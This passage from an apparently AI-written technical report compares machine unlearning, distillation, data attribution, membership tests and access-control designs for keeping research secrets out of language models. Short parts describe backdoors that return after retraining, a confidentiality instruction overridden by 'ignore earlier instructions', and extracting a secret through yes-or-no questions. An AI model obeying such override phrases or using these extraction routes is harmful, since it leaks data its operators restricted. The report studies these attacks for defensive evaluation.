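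Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the withdrawn questions in many different styles before unlearning, so that the edit has to suppress the name itself. With this change, no names returned once the edit had run for 50 steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about retained authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 with the original wording.

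Other methods are designed to make a model resistant to later training. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) warns that a model that relearns little of what was removed can also be much worse at learning new tasks. A lab that wants to keep training its research assistant would need to measure both relearning and the ability to learn new tasks.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when an edit makes a model behave as if it had never been trained on the unwanted material. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the reference model's, including on Korean text.

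The adjusted model learned Korean much faster than the reference model when both were trained on it. It had behaved as if it had never learned Korean, but its weights still contained knowledge that sped up relearning. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

This suggests a two-stage method. The lab first applies ordinary unlearning, then distils the edited model into a new one with random starting weights. The new model learns from the edited model's outputs, so it doesn't acquire secrets that remain in the edited model's weights but don't appear in those outputs. In the tests, distillation made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods the researchers tried. But the method depends on the first stage, because any secret that still appears in the edited model's outputs can pass to the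 new one.

Starting with random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. Each damaged weight is

(1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1, an edited weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.3, the result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computing power of that retraining.

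Distillation therefore saves only a modest amount of compute. If the secret documents entered only in fine-tuning, repeating that stage takes less compute and is safer. Distillation is more useful when the documents entered early in the main training and nobody can identify them all, because the method needed labels for only about 0.01% of the original training data. Most of the evidence comes from small models and broad abilities, such as a language or multiplication, so the method's effect on a single recipe is less certain.

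### What output tests cannot prove

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a model's outputs can establish that the model has lost its internal knowledge. They take a model with suitable outputs and add the original model's internal features to it, connected to the output by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, so every output test gives the same result, even though the model now contains the original features.

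In the toy case, this would mean keeping the retrained weights (0.43, 0.36) and storing the old ones beside them, multiplied by zero. The old weights would not affect the model's answers, but anyone who opened the file could read them.

The researchers also used 14 ordinary unlearning methods to make a small image classifier forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all the edited networks recognised the digit at most 0.6% of the time, but no approximate method matched retrained networks on every internal measurement. Some methods left the knowledge in place, and others removed more than retraining would.

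In another experiment, they edited the last layer of a network to remove a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. The edit reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After one more training step that included a few images with the pattern, the rate returned to between 76% and 100%, while a network that had never contained the backdoor stayed at 1% to 2%. They did not test language models, but Lee and colleagues' experiment shows the same gap between outputs and weights in a small language model.

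The proof matters most for someone who holds the weights. An employee who could only ask questions would learn nothing extra from an edited model that answered every possible question as a retrained one would. But a lab can test only a sample of questions, and later training or rounding the weights can change the answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing each layer with several models retrained without the withdrawn data. This is a better check, but it requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. A lab could make the comparison on a small model to choose an unlearning method, though the result might not hold for the large one.

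Tests can also miss a successful deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models, leaving out known examples. A standard test on the outputs failed to detect many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it more of the model's internal activations.

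They also calculated how many separate measurements a test needs to recognise each of *n* single deletions. If its response to a wrong deletion may be at most a fraction ρ of its response to the right one, a test that adds up weighted measurements needs at least

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²)

of them. For 1,000 documents and ρ = 0.1, that is 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91. A test with fewer measurements cannot reliably tell all the deletions apart.

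Withdrawing a whole project is harder to check, because removing some of its documents can produce nearly the same response as removing all of them. Luo and colleagues also compared 20 methods on a simple task in which a model learned combinations of colours and shapes. Only retraining from scratch reliably deleted every combination.

### The case for unlearning

Supporters of unlearning can argue that many of these tests are stricter than a lab needs. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. Employees who use an assistant cannot retrain it, and the lab decides how to round the weights. An edit also takes far less computing than full retraining, so it could shorten the time the secrets are exposed while the lab prepares a clean model.

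The strongest evidence for unlearning concerns facts learned in fine-tuning, the method many labs would use to add project reports. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birth years and then tried to make it forget them. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the earlier accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% by guessing, so these edits came close to removing the facts. After unlearning with RMU, retraining recovered most of the accuracy.

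*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks of unlearning in image-and-text models for relying on such artificial facts, added by fine-tuning. The objection is fair if a company wants to remove something a model learned in its original training, but it matters less to a lab whose secrets entered the model through fine-tuning.

However, the birth-year result may not apply to research reports, because it comes from one dataset of isolated facts, whereas reports repeat and explain their findings. The model also learned about the fictitious authors in TOFU through fine-tuning, yet Yoon and colleagues found that most of their names came back after unlearning unless the forget set was paraphrased. The success of unlearning therefore depends heavily on the method and on the wording of the forget set.

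A lab could reasonably use unlearning to reduce disclosure to its own staff, provided it tests indirect questions and repeats the tests whenever it trains the model further or rounds its weights. The evidence is too weak to justify giving the edited weights to a customer who must not learn the secret. Distilling the model after unlearning would be safer, and retraining without the documents would be safer still.

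### Hiding facts with retrieved instructions

In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a search index to hide facts without changing the model's weights. For each secret subject, they add an entry containing a description of the subject and an instruction to keep the subject confidential. The description lets a search find the entry when someone asks about the subject. The software then places the whole entry in the model's input, and the model should refuse to answer.

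This works even for models whose weights the user cannot change. Wang and colleagues tested it on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7b-chat, and found that it outperformed three other kinds of unlearning and resisted attempts to override the instruction. It requires no training and does not affect answers on other subjects. A lab could also add the instruction only for people without clearance, whereas a single set of edited weights would apply to everyone.

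Later tests of a similar approach were less favourable. *DUET* (2026) describes a fixed instruction, used without a search, that told a model to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter. On 500 questions, the instruction reduced the score for disclosed knowledge from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose back to 37.62 when users told the model to ignore earlier instructions. When a model was instead trained to behave as if it always had the instruction, the same attack raised its score only from 5.98 to 7.27.

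The retrieved version has further weaknesses in a research lab. If a question is indirect, the search may miss the entry, and the model then never receives the instruction. The entry also describes the secret subject, so it is sensitive and needs an access control list. Someone who copies the weights can question the model without the index, and therefore without the instruction.

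## Finding out what a trained model knew and whom it told

Removing a secret from a model does not reveal who learned it beforehand. If the secret later appears in a competitor's product or a newspaper, an investigator needs to know which models had learned it and which people got it from them. A lab can record almost everything about how a trained model is used, except which documents its answers came from.

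### Four records and a missing link

| Record | What it should contain | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training manifest | Every document in a training run, with its version, a hash of its text and the number of passes over it | Whether the model trained on a document |
| Model lineage | The earlier models that each model started from or learned from | Whether a document could have reached the model through another one |
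| Query log | The person, the agent, the time and the exact model version | Who could have asked about the secret |
| Stored conversations | The full prompts, the answers and the settings used to generate them | What each person received |

An investigator has to read the first two together, because a distilled model's manifest does not list the documents the older model trained on. The manifest should also link summaries and other derived copies to the original document.

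Unlike the lookup log of a search index, these records do not show which documents an answer came from. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a 2026 survey of data provenance, notes that current language models are not designed to link their outputs to source data.

The direct way to test the link between a document and a model's answer is to retrain the model without that document and ask the same question again. If fine-tuning takes two days and the manifest lists 10,000 documents, testing them one after another would take about 55 years, so researchers estimate the link instead.

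### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly less. In its simplest form, the influence of document *d* on answer *a* is

*g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_d

Here *g*_d is the document's gradient, a list of how the model's error on the document changes as each weight increases, and *g*ₐ is the same list for the answer. *H*, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers that describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

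In the toy model from the first section, training on documents A and B left the weights at 0.5 and 0.4. At those weights, A's gradient is (−1.1, −1.1) and B's is (0.5, 1). Suppose the investigator wants to know which document pushed the model towards answering 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The gradient for that answer is (−0.5, 0).

The methods that need the least computation leave out *H*, multiply the gradients number by number and add up the products. This gives 0.55 for A and −0.25 for B, so A seems to have encouraged the answer and B to have discouraged it. With *H*, whose rows here are (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), the scores become 2.2 and 0.5, so B seems to have encouraged it too. The formula also assumes that training continued until the error reached its minimum, which is not true of the toy model and rarely true of large ones.

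For a model with a billion weights, *H* would contain a billion times a billion numbers, so every practical method approximates it. The software must also calculate gradients for the training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 2,400 GPU hours to compare such methods on many versions of a model with four billion weights.

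Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the texts with the highest influence scores are the ones a model learned a fact from. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. For each fact that only the model with those sentences had learned, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. In one text collection, at most 35% of these sentences mentioned both names, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. Many of the others mentioned only one. Such a sentence may have influenced the model, but it would not help an investigator find the source of a fact.

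Results for larger models are also modest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact scored in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the documents.

A research secret can be harder to trace when many documents repeat it. If 20 reports describe the same failed run, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each can have a low score even though together they taught the model the fact. Yu and colleagues measured a related effect by fine-tuning a model on documents about invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents that one method found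 fell from about 90% to less than 10%. For another method, it fell from 70% to 45%.

The researchers traced much of the failure to two causes. The usual methods average over a whole document, although only a few words state the fact, and they give little weight to words the model predicts confidently. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, the word's gradient is a hundredth as large as under the alternative measure the researchers tried. Using that measure and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

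This is encouraging for a lab that adds secrets by fine-tuning, but the test answers were single tokens, whereas a research assistant writes paragraphs that may draw on many reports. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame".

### Matching the wording or the meaning

A cheaper approach is to search the training documents for text that resembles the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It works as follows:

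1. Before anyone asks a question, the software sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. It can then look up any phrase almost as one finds a name in a directory.
2. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
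4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by the words they share with the whole conversation.

The tool searched 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. A lab's 10,000 reports would be a tiny collection by comparison.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned them elsewhere or put them together independently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer. In a leak investigation, it is a more serious error to treat the lack of a match as proof that the model did not learn from a document, because a model may paraphrase the report on run 17 without repeating any long passage from it.

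Even small changes can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source.

Searching by meaning can find paraphrases, but it also finds documents that are only on the same subject. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test to separate the two. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked questions about them, sometimes in disguised forms. The collection also included decoys that kept an article's subject and style but omitted or changed the facts needed for the answer.

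The best ordinary search placed a correct source among its first ten results in 37.3% of cases. A ranking model trained on answers with known sources raised this to 52.2%, so an investigator who read all ten results would still miss the source almost half the time. A lab could train a similar ranking model by asking its own model questions about reports listed in the manifest.

### Models that report their sources

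Some developers try to build tracing into the model itself. Guide Labs says in its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that its model with eight billion weights can trace any text it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data. The company reports that over 84% of the contribution to each predicted token passes through the model's concepts, and that the model ranks a passage containing a known concept above one without it 96.2% of the time.

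Both figures concern concepts, and neither measures whether the model identifies the right documents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a later technical report by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), explains that the link to training data is a similarity search. Software turns a piece of the answer into an embedding and searches an 808-gigabyte index of about 11 billion training passages for the nearest. The company's researchers call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

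The search has a reported success rate of 96.8%, measured by taking passages from the index and checking whether a search for each one found it again. This test measures how well the index works, but it does not show that the model learned what it wrote from the passages the search returns.

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer when a developer adds a special code to the question. The models named the correct one of five datasets about 96% of the time. A lab could treat each project as a dataset and use the model's reply to decide which project to investigate. But the five datasets, which included medical conversations and facts about invented authors, were easy to tell apart, while reports from neighbouring research projects may be very similar. A separate small classifier did slightly better, at about 98%, so a lab could try this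 without retraining its main model.

Naming a single document is much harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained a model with seven billion weights to cite the titles of its training documents from memory. When they only added the title to the end of each text, 2.4% of its citations were correct on the two of four tests that covered scientific papers and invented documents. They then added about seven times as much artificial training text, with questions and answers that connected facts to titles in both directions. This raised the share of correct citations to 24% to 33% across the four tests.

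*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes another design, in which each prediction depends on stored patterns that researchers can inspect. The design works for single tokens so far, and the paper leaves identifying source documents to future work.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular document. A lab can look this up if it has a complete manifest, so it needs the test only if the manifest is missing or unreliable, or if it suspects that another company trained a model on its secrets.

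The simplest tests of whether a model trained on a document measure how well it predicts the text, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. But some texts are easy to predict even for models that haven't trained on them, so stronger tests compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the document and some without it, to see which group it resembles.

Researchers often measure membership inference tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a random training document a higher score than a random outside document. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well the strongest kind of test can work. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained on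 each text once. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion.

The test worked better when a model saw the same text twice. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning often repeats documents, which should help an investigator, but simpler tests still do poorly on fine-tuned models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.59 for the existing tests it compared. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of documents outside the training set, those tests caught only about 10% to 18% of the training documents.

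Suppose a lab suspects that a competitor trained on 100 of its 1,000 reports. Even at the top of that range, a test would flag about 18 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so five out of six flagged reports would be false alarms.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of them compared older training texts with texts written after the model's training ended. A test can tell the two sets apart by subject and style without detecting whether the model was trained on a text.

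### Planted markers

A lab can prepare for such questions by adding something recognisable to the documents before training. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used passages about an invented entity and its characteristics. A model that can answer questions about this entity must have learned from those passages or from something derived from them. The markers survived further training, and the owner can check for them without access to the weights.

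*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a less visible method, in which the owner uses a secret key to give the documents' wording a faint statistical pattern. A model fine-tuned on the documents tends to repeat the pattern in its answers, where the owner can test for it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses another set of markers and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing, well above the membership tests, which don't use a planted signal.

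Suppose a lab adds an invented test run to the training copy of document 412 but not to the copy in the search index. It gives the run a final score chosen at random from 1,000 plausible values, so a model that had never learned about the run would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the score. If a leaked text later mentions the run, the leak must have come from the trained model or the training files, and the investigator does not need to check the index's lookup log.

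An invented result trained into a model as a marker does not identify which user leaked it. A lab could divide 40 users equally among four models with different markers, which would narrow the list of possible leakers to ten, but it would have to fine-tune four models. The method fails if the leaker passes on only the real result, so a missing marker does not rule out the model as the source. An invented result could also mislead the lab's own researchers and agents, so it should be unimportant, and someone outside the project should keep a list of the markers.

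### A leaked secret and 40 users

Suppose a newspaper reports that run 17 failed after the team doubled the learning rate at step 40,000. The manifests and lineage records show that only one model learned from document 412, and 40 people had access to that model. The query log shows that nine of them never used the model before the article appeared. If the log is complete, those nine did not get the secret by questioning the model through their own accounts.

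The investigator then searches the model's stored answers to the other 31 users, first for the exact wording and then for similar meaning, and finds suspicious passages in seven users' conversations. How far this narrows the list depends on the search's error rates. If exactly one of the 31 leaked what the model had told them, and all were equally likely to have done so, each starts with about a 3% probability of being the leaker. If the search flags the leaker 80% of the time and each innocent user 20% of the time, that probability rises to about 12% for each of the seven and falls to about 0.7% for each of the other 24. There is still an 18% chance that the leaker is among those 24.

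Better search software would reduce this figure, but some disclosures leave little to find. The model may have given the secret as advice, or built it into code as a setting. A user can also obtain a number without the model stating it. If the learning rate has 32 plausible values, five yes-or-no questions can identify it, because each answer rules out half the remaining values. The stored answers would contain only "yes" and "no", and the questions might be spread over several weeks.

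With retrieval, the investigator would not have to interpret the assistant's answers. If a complete lookup log showed that the service had released document 412 to only six of the 40 people, the other 34 could not have received its text from the service under their own accounts, though any of them could still have got the secret from a colleague or a derived copy. With the trained model, all 31 users queried a model whose weights contained the secret, so any of their conversations could have disclosed it.

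Stored conversations can still provide strong evidence against a user. If the model's answer to that user gives the run, the change and the step number, the lab can show that the user received the secret, even if it cannot prove which document supplied it. If the answer is less explicit, the lab could retrain the model without document 412 and give both versions the same prompts several times. If only the original model gives the answer, the document probably mattered. If both do, the model may have learned the fact from another report, but the user still received it.

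With a separate adapter for each project, this test would take much less computation, because the investigator could detach one adapter and repeat the prompts without retraining. The system could also log which adapter it attached for each question. Someone who had never used the project's adapter would then be in much the same position as someone who had never received the document from the search service, provided the general model and the other adapters did not contain the secret. The investigator would still have to read the answers given to people who had used the adapter. Neither log would show the questions an engineer asked after copying the weights to another computer, so the lab also needs a record of who copies the model files.

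## Three withdrawals compared: an employee, a project and a model

This section compares the designs on the same numbers, using an invented lab with 300 researchers and ten equal projects. Each project has 5,000 research documents, for a total of 50,000. Each researcher asks an internal assistant 20 questions in an eight-hour day, and with an index each question leads to one lookup. At the start, all 300 researchers may read everything. This is the best case for a model trained on every document, because the all-documents rule then excludes nobody.

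The lab considers four designs:

- **Index:** a general model searches all 50,000 documents.
- **Shared model:** the lab fine-tunes one model on everything and retrains it every month.
- **Adapters:** a general model has ten adapters, one for each project.
- **Mixed:** the lab fine-tunes a model on 10,000 documents about general methods, which it expects to leave open to all staff, and keeps the other 40,000, with its current secrets, in an index.

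### Prices and delays

A document of 30,000 characters is about 7,500 tokens, so the whole collection is about 375 million tokens. Together AI, which sells fine-tuning, charges for the training tokens multiplied by the number of passes, plus the tokens used for evaluation. The invented lab makes three passes, and the figures below leave out evaluation. They use the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* from November 2026. Training costs $5.61 per million tokens for Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion.

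| Training job | Tokens processed | Inkling | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 documents | 1,125 million | $6,311 | $36,000 |
| 45,000 documents, leaving out one project | 1,012.5 million | $5,680 | $32,400 |
| 10,000 documents on general methods | 225 million | $1,262 | $7,200 |
| One project's 5,000 documents | 112.5 million | $631 | $3,600 |

Thinking Machines trains adapters, so even the "shared model" priced here is a general model with one large adapter. Changing all the weights would probably cost more. Ten project adapters cost about as much in total as the shared model, which agrees with Fleshman and colleagues' finding that total computing time stayed roughly the same however they divided the documents. Building the index costs far less, about $49 to embed the whole collection at the $0.13 per million tokens that OpenAI's *Pricing* lists for its larger embedding model.

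For a lab with 300 researchers, even $36,000 is a small sum, so the price of fine-tuning affects the choice less than the time it takes. Retraining could cost far more if the secrets had entered during the model's main training. Microsoft tells customers of its tuning product to expect a few hours to several days. The invented lab needs two days to tune the shared model and, in proportion, about five hours to tune one adapter.

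The index and the adapter service both read a copy of the project groups that can be up to four hours old. The four-hour delay is an assumption, but it is within the range that vendors document.

### An employee leaves a project

Mara, a researcher, moves to a joint venture with an outside company, and the lab withdraws her access to project 7. She keeps access to the other nine projects, and her 299 colleagues keep access to all ten.

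With the index, an administrator removes her from the project's group. She makes 2.5 lookups an hour, so a four-hour window exposes up to 10 lookups. If she spreads them evenly over the projects, only one of the 10 concerns project 7.

With adapters, the window is the same, because the service checks the same group list before it attaches adapter 7. Mara's departure would be harder to handle if a shared key unlocked the adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, which unlocks an adapter when the input contains a secret key. The method does not protect against someone who legitimately holds the key, and the paper's remedy for a stolen key is to replace it. The lab would therefore have to issue a new key to the 299 people who remain, which it avoids by checking Mara's account instead.

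The lab can block Mara from the shared model within minutes, but she then loses its help with the nine projects she may still read about. Or it can let her keep using the model until the next monthly run, then train a second version for her on 45,000 documents. If departures are spread evenly over a 30-day month, the wait is 15 days on average, plus two days for training. The first 15 days include about 11 working days, in which Mara can ask more than 200 questions. The second version costs $5,680 and serves only her, while everyone else stays on the old one. If a colleague later leaves project 3, the lab will need a third version.

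In the mixed design, Mara loses access to the current secrets as quickly as she does with the index. She keeps access to the general methods, which the lab trained into the weights because all staff are allowed to know them.

None of the designs affects what Mara remembers or has written in her own notes. If she has worked on project 7 for two years, her memory and notes probably matter more than the 10 lookups.

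### The lab closes a project

Project 7 now produces a training recipe that the lab considers too valuable to share widely. The lab restricts the project to 20 people, so 280 lose access on the same day.

With the index, an administrator replaces one group on the project's ACL. Up to 2,800 lookups fall within the four-hour window, and about 280 of them concern project 7 if the questions are evenly spread. The number could be much higher if people hear about the closure beforehand and look up what they are about to lose. The lab can prevent this by taking the project's records out of the search and restoring them four hours later, when every copy of the group list is up to date. The 20 members would then be unable to search those records for half a working day.

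The adapter design allows the same precaution. The lab can unload adapter 7 for everyone in minutes and later load it again for the 20, all without a training run. However, the other nine adapters may contain traces of the recipe if someone filed a project 7 report under another project.

Retraining the shared model takes two days, during which the lab can either block 280 people from their research assistant or let them ask up to 11,200 more questions. Afterwards the lab maintains two models, one for the 20 and one for the rest. If it has distilled a smaller model from the old one, it must replace that model too.

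The closure also exposes a weakness of the mixed design. Up to 1,000 of the 10,000 documents on general methods may have come from project 7, and the lab classified them as general before anyone knew how valuable the recipe would be. If some of them explain the recipe, the lab has to retrain on the other 9,000, which takes about nine hours and costs $1,136.

### The model loses its clearance

In the last withdrawal, the lab removes the model's access to the 50,000 documents but leaves people's access unchanged. The lab wants to offer its assistant to customers, who are not allowed to learn anything from those documents.

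If the documents are in an index, the lab withdraws the model's access by cancelling the credential its software uses to search them. Access tokens already issued may keep working for about an hour. The lab also has to clear the assistant's open sessions, caches and stored memories, and any other derived copies that customers could reach. The weights never depended on the documents, so customers can use the same model.

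A model trained on the documents can't lose them through a change of credentials. The lab has three options, and may need more than one:

1. **Replace it.** The lab offers customers the original model from before the fine-tuning, which takes minutes if it kept a copy. If customers should have some of the lab's knowledge, it trains a new version on documents cleared for publication.
2. **Confine it.** Cleared researchers keep the old model on servers that customers' requests never reach.
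3. **Retire it.** The lab stops running the old model everywhere and deletes or locks away its weights.

Editing the old model is no substitute, because the supposedly removed knowledge may come back after further training.

Plans by the US Department of Defense closely resemble confinement. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, AI models could previously process classified material but not be trained on it. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the companies' staff would need a security clearance to see the data. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* cites Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He is less concerned about the public learning the secrets than about one model serving people with different clearances, a problem that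 a secure building does not solve.

Retiring a model requires a search for its copies. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* cites RAND's list of environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and customers' own premises. The invented lab would have to check all of these, plus backups and researchers' private experiments. Retiring an adapter requires the same search, because an engineer may have permanently added its numbers to the general model for speed and saved the result. Detaching the adapter would leave that merged copy unchanged.

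A company may also keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and from then on of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made the promise for reasons such as research and the possible welfare of the models. But if a company made this promise and then trained an important internal model on secrets, it couldn't delete the model without breaking the promise. It would have to encrypt the weights, restrict who holds the key, and treat the archive as a copy of the documents for as long as the secrets matter.

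### A newly cleared person

A month after closing project 7, the lab admits a 21st member, Tomas, who is already allowed to read the other nine projects. With the index or the adapters, he waits up to four hours for the group list to update. With the shared model, he can use the old version within minutes, because he is cleared for everything in it. The shared model is the fastest in this one case, although it lacks the newest results. A report is added to the index at its next update, but to the weights only at the next training run, 15 days later on average.

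A contractor cleared only for project 7 would be harder to serve, because they couldn't use either version of the shared model. The lab would have to spend five hours and $631 on a model for that project. If the lab used adapters, it would already have one.

### The four designs side by side

The costs in the table are for Inkling, and cover computing only.

| Change | Design | Time to effect | Computing cost | What remains unsolved | What the lab can prove |
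|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves project 7 | Index | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Open sessions and notes | Which passages her account received |
| | Shared model | Minutes if she loses the whole model; otherwise 15 days on average, plus 2 for training | None, or $5,680 | One more version to maintain | Her questions and answers, but not their sources |
| | Adapters | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Open sessions and notes | Which of her questions used adapter 7 |
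| | Mixed | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Open sessions and notes | As with the index, for current secrets |
| Project 7 closes to all but 20 | Index | Minutes if taken offline; otherwise up to 4 hours | Almost none | Summaries and code based on the project | Who received which passages before the closure |
| | Shared model | Minutes if 280 people lose it; 2 days to retrain | $5,680 | The old version and models distilled from it | That the new version's training list omits the project |
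| | Adapters | Minutes if unloaded; otherwise up to 4 hours | None | Misfiled documents in other adapters | Who used adapter 7 before the closure |
| | Mixed | As with the index; about 9 hours if the weights need retraining | Up to $1,136 | Documents wrongly classed as general | As with the index, plus the new training list |
| The model loses clearance | Index | About an hour | None | Caches and stored memories | Which passages the model received |
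| | Shared model | Minutes to switch to the original model | None, unless customers need a new version | Every copy of the old weights | Which known copies are gone, but not that no others exist |
| | Adapters | Minutes to detach all ten | None | Adapter files and merged copies | That the service attached no adapter |
| | Mixed | About an hour, with a switch to the original model | None | Copies of the weights with general methods | As with the index for current secrets; as with the shared model for the rest |
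| Tomas gains access | Index | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Nothing | When access began and what he received |
| | Shared model | Minutes | None | The newest reports are missing | When access began |
| | Adapters | Up to 4 hours | None | The newest reports are missing | When access began and which questions used adapter 7 |
| | Mixed | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Nothing for current secrets | As with the index |

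Adapters match the index when whole projects open or close, but they do worse when the lab withdraws a single document, because the adapter needs five hours of retraining while the index only has to delete that document's records. Adapters may also do worse on questions that involve several projects, since combining them worked poorly in tests by Fleshman and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues add that separate sets of weights split up what a single model could have learned from all the material together.

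### The mixed design

The mixed design separates methods that stay useful for years and are safe to share among staff from facts that may have to be withdrawn. The invented lab sorts whole documents into one group or the other, which is crude because a report on a general method usually contains secret results too.

Researchers have tried to make the separation within each sentence. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks facts up in an external database instead of memorising them, and can forget chosen facts while keeping its general performance. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extend the idea from facts in a fixed format to any short piece of text. It works as follows:

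1. Before training, software marks each short passage that states a fact and writes a question that the passage answers.
2. During training, the model learns to predict the text around the marked passages but not the passages themselves. It also learns to produce an embedding at the point where a fact belongs, close to the embedding of the matching question.
3. When the trained model reaches such a point in an answer, software searches a store of facts with that embedding, inserts the closest match, and lets the model continue.

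In the sentence "The team doubled the learning rate at step 40,000", the number would go into the store and the rest of the sentence would train the weights. Each stored fact has a link to its source document, so a lab could apply the document's access control list to the fact, log the fact's release, and delete the fact along with the document.

A version with 360 million weights predicted text better than a public model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of factual questions it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini. These are strong results for such small models, but the facts came from public text, mainly Wikipedia. The method can fail to protect a research lab's secrets in two ways. If the marking software misses a fact, the model trains on it like any other text. The secret may also lie in the unmarked part of the sentence, since a competitor would learn something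 just from knowing that the team doubled the learning rate so late. Deleting an entry can also lead to wrong answers, because the search inserts the closest entry that remains and the model may then output a number from another run.

Training may convey some know-how better than retrieval. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons. This raised its accuracy at predicting which of two research ideas would work better from 51.9% to 77%, while models that only retrieved papers stayed near chance. Newer models make better use of retrieved experience. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Showing it three related past runs cut its error by 39%, and in four of five collections it then beat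 the best statistical predictor trained on the same past runs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that the weakest of 13 models, given relevant research knowledge, ranked proposed changes to an experiment better than the strongest model without it. A lab should therefore test whether retrieval is good enough before it trains secrets into weights to improve quality.

### Assumptions that would reverse the ranking

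On the invented lab's numbers, the index handles withdrawals best overall and the shared model worst. Several changes to the assumptions would alter this.

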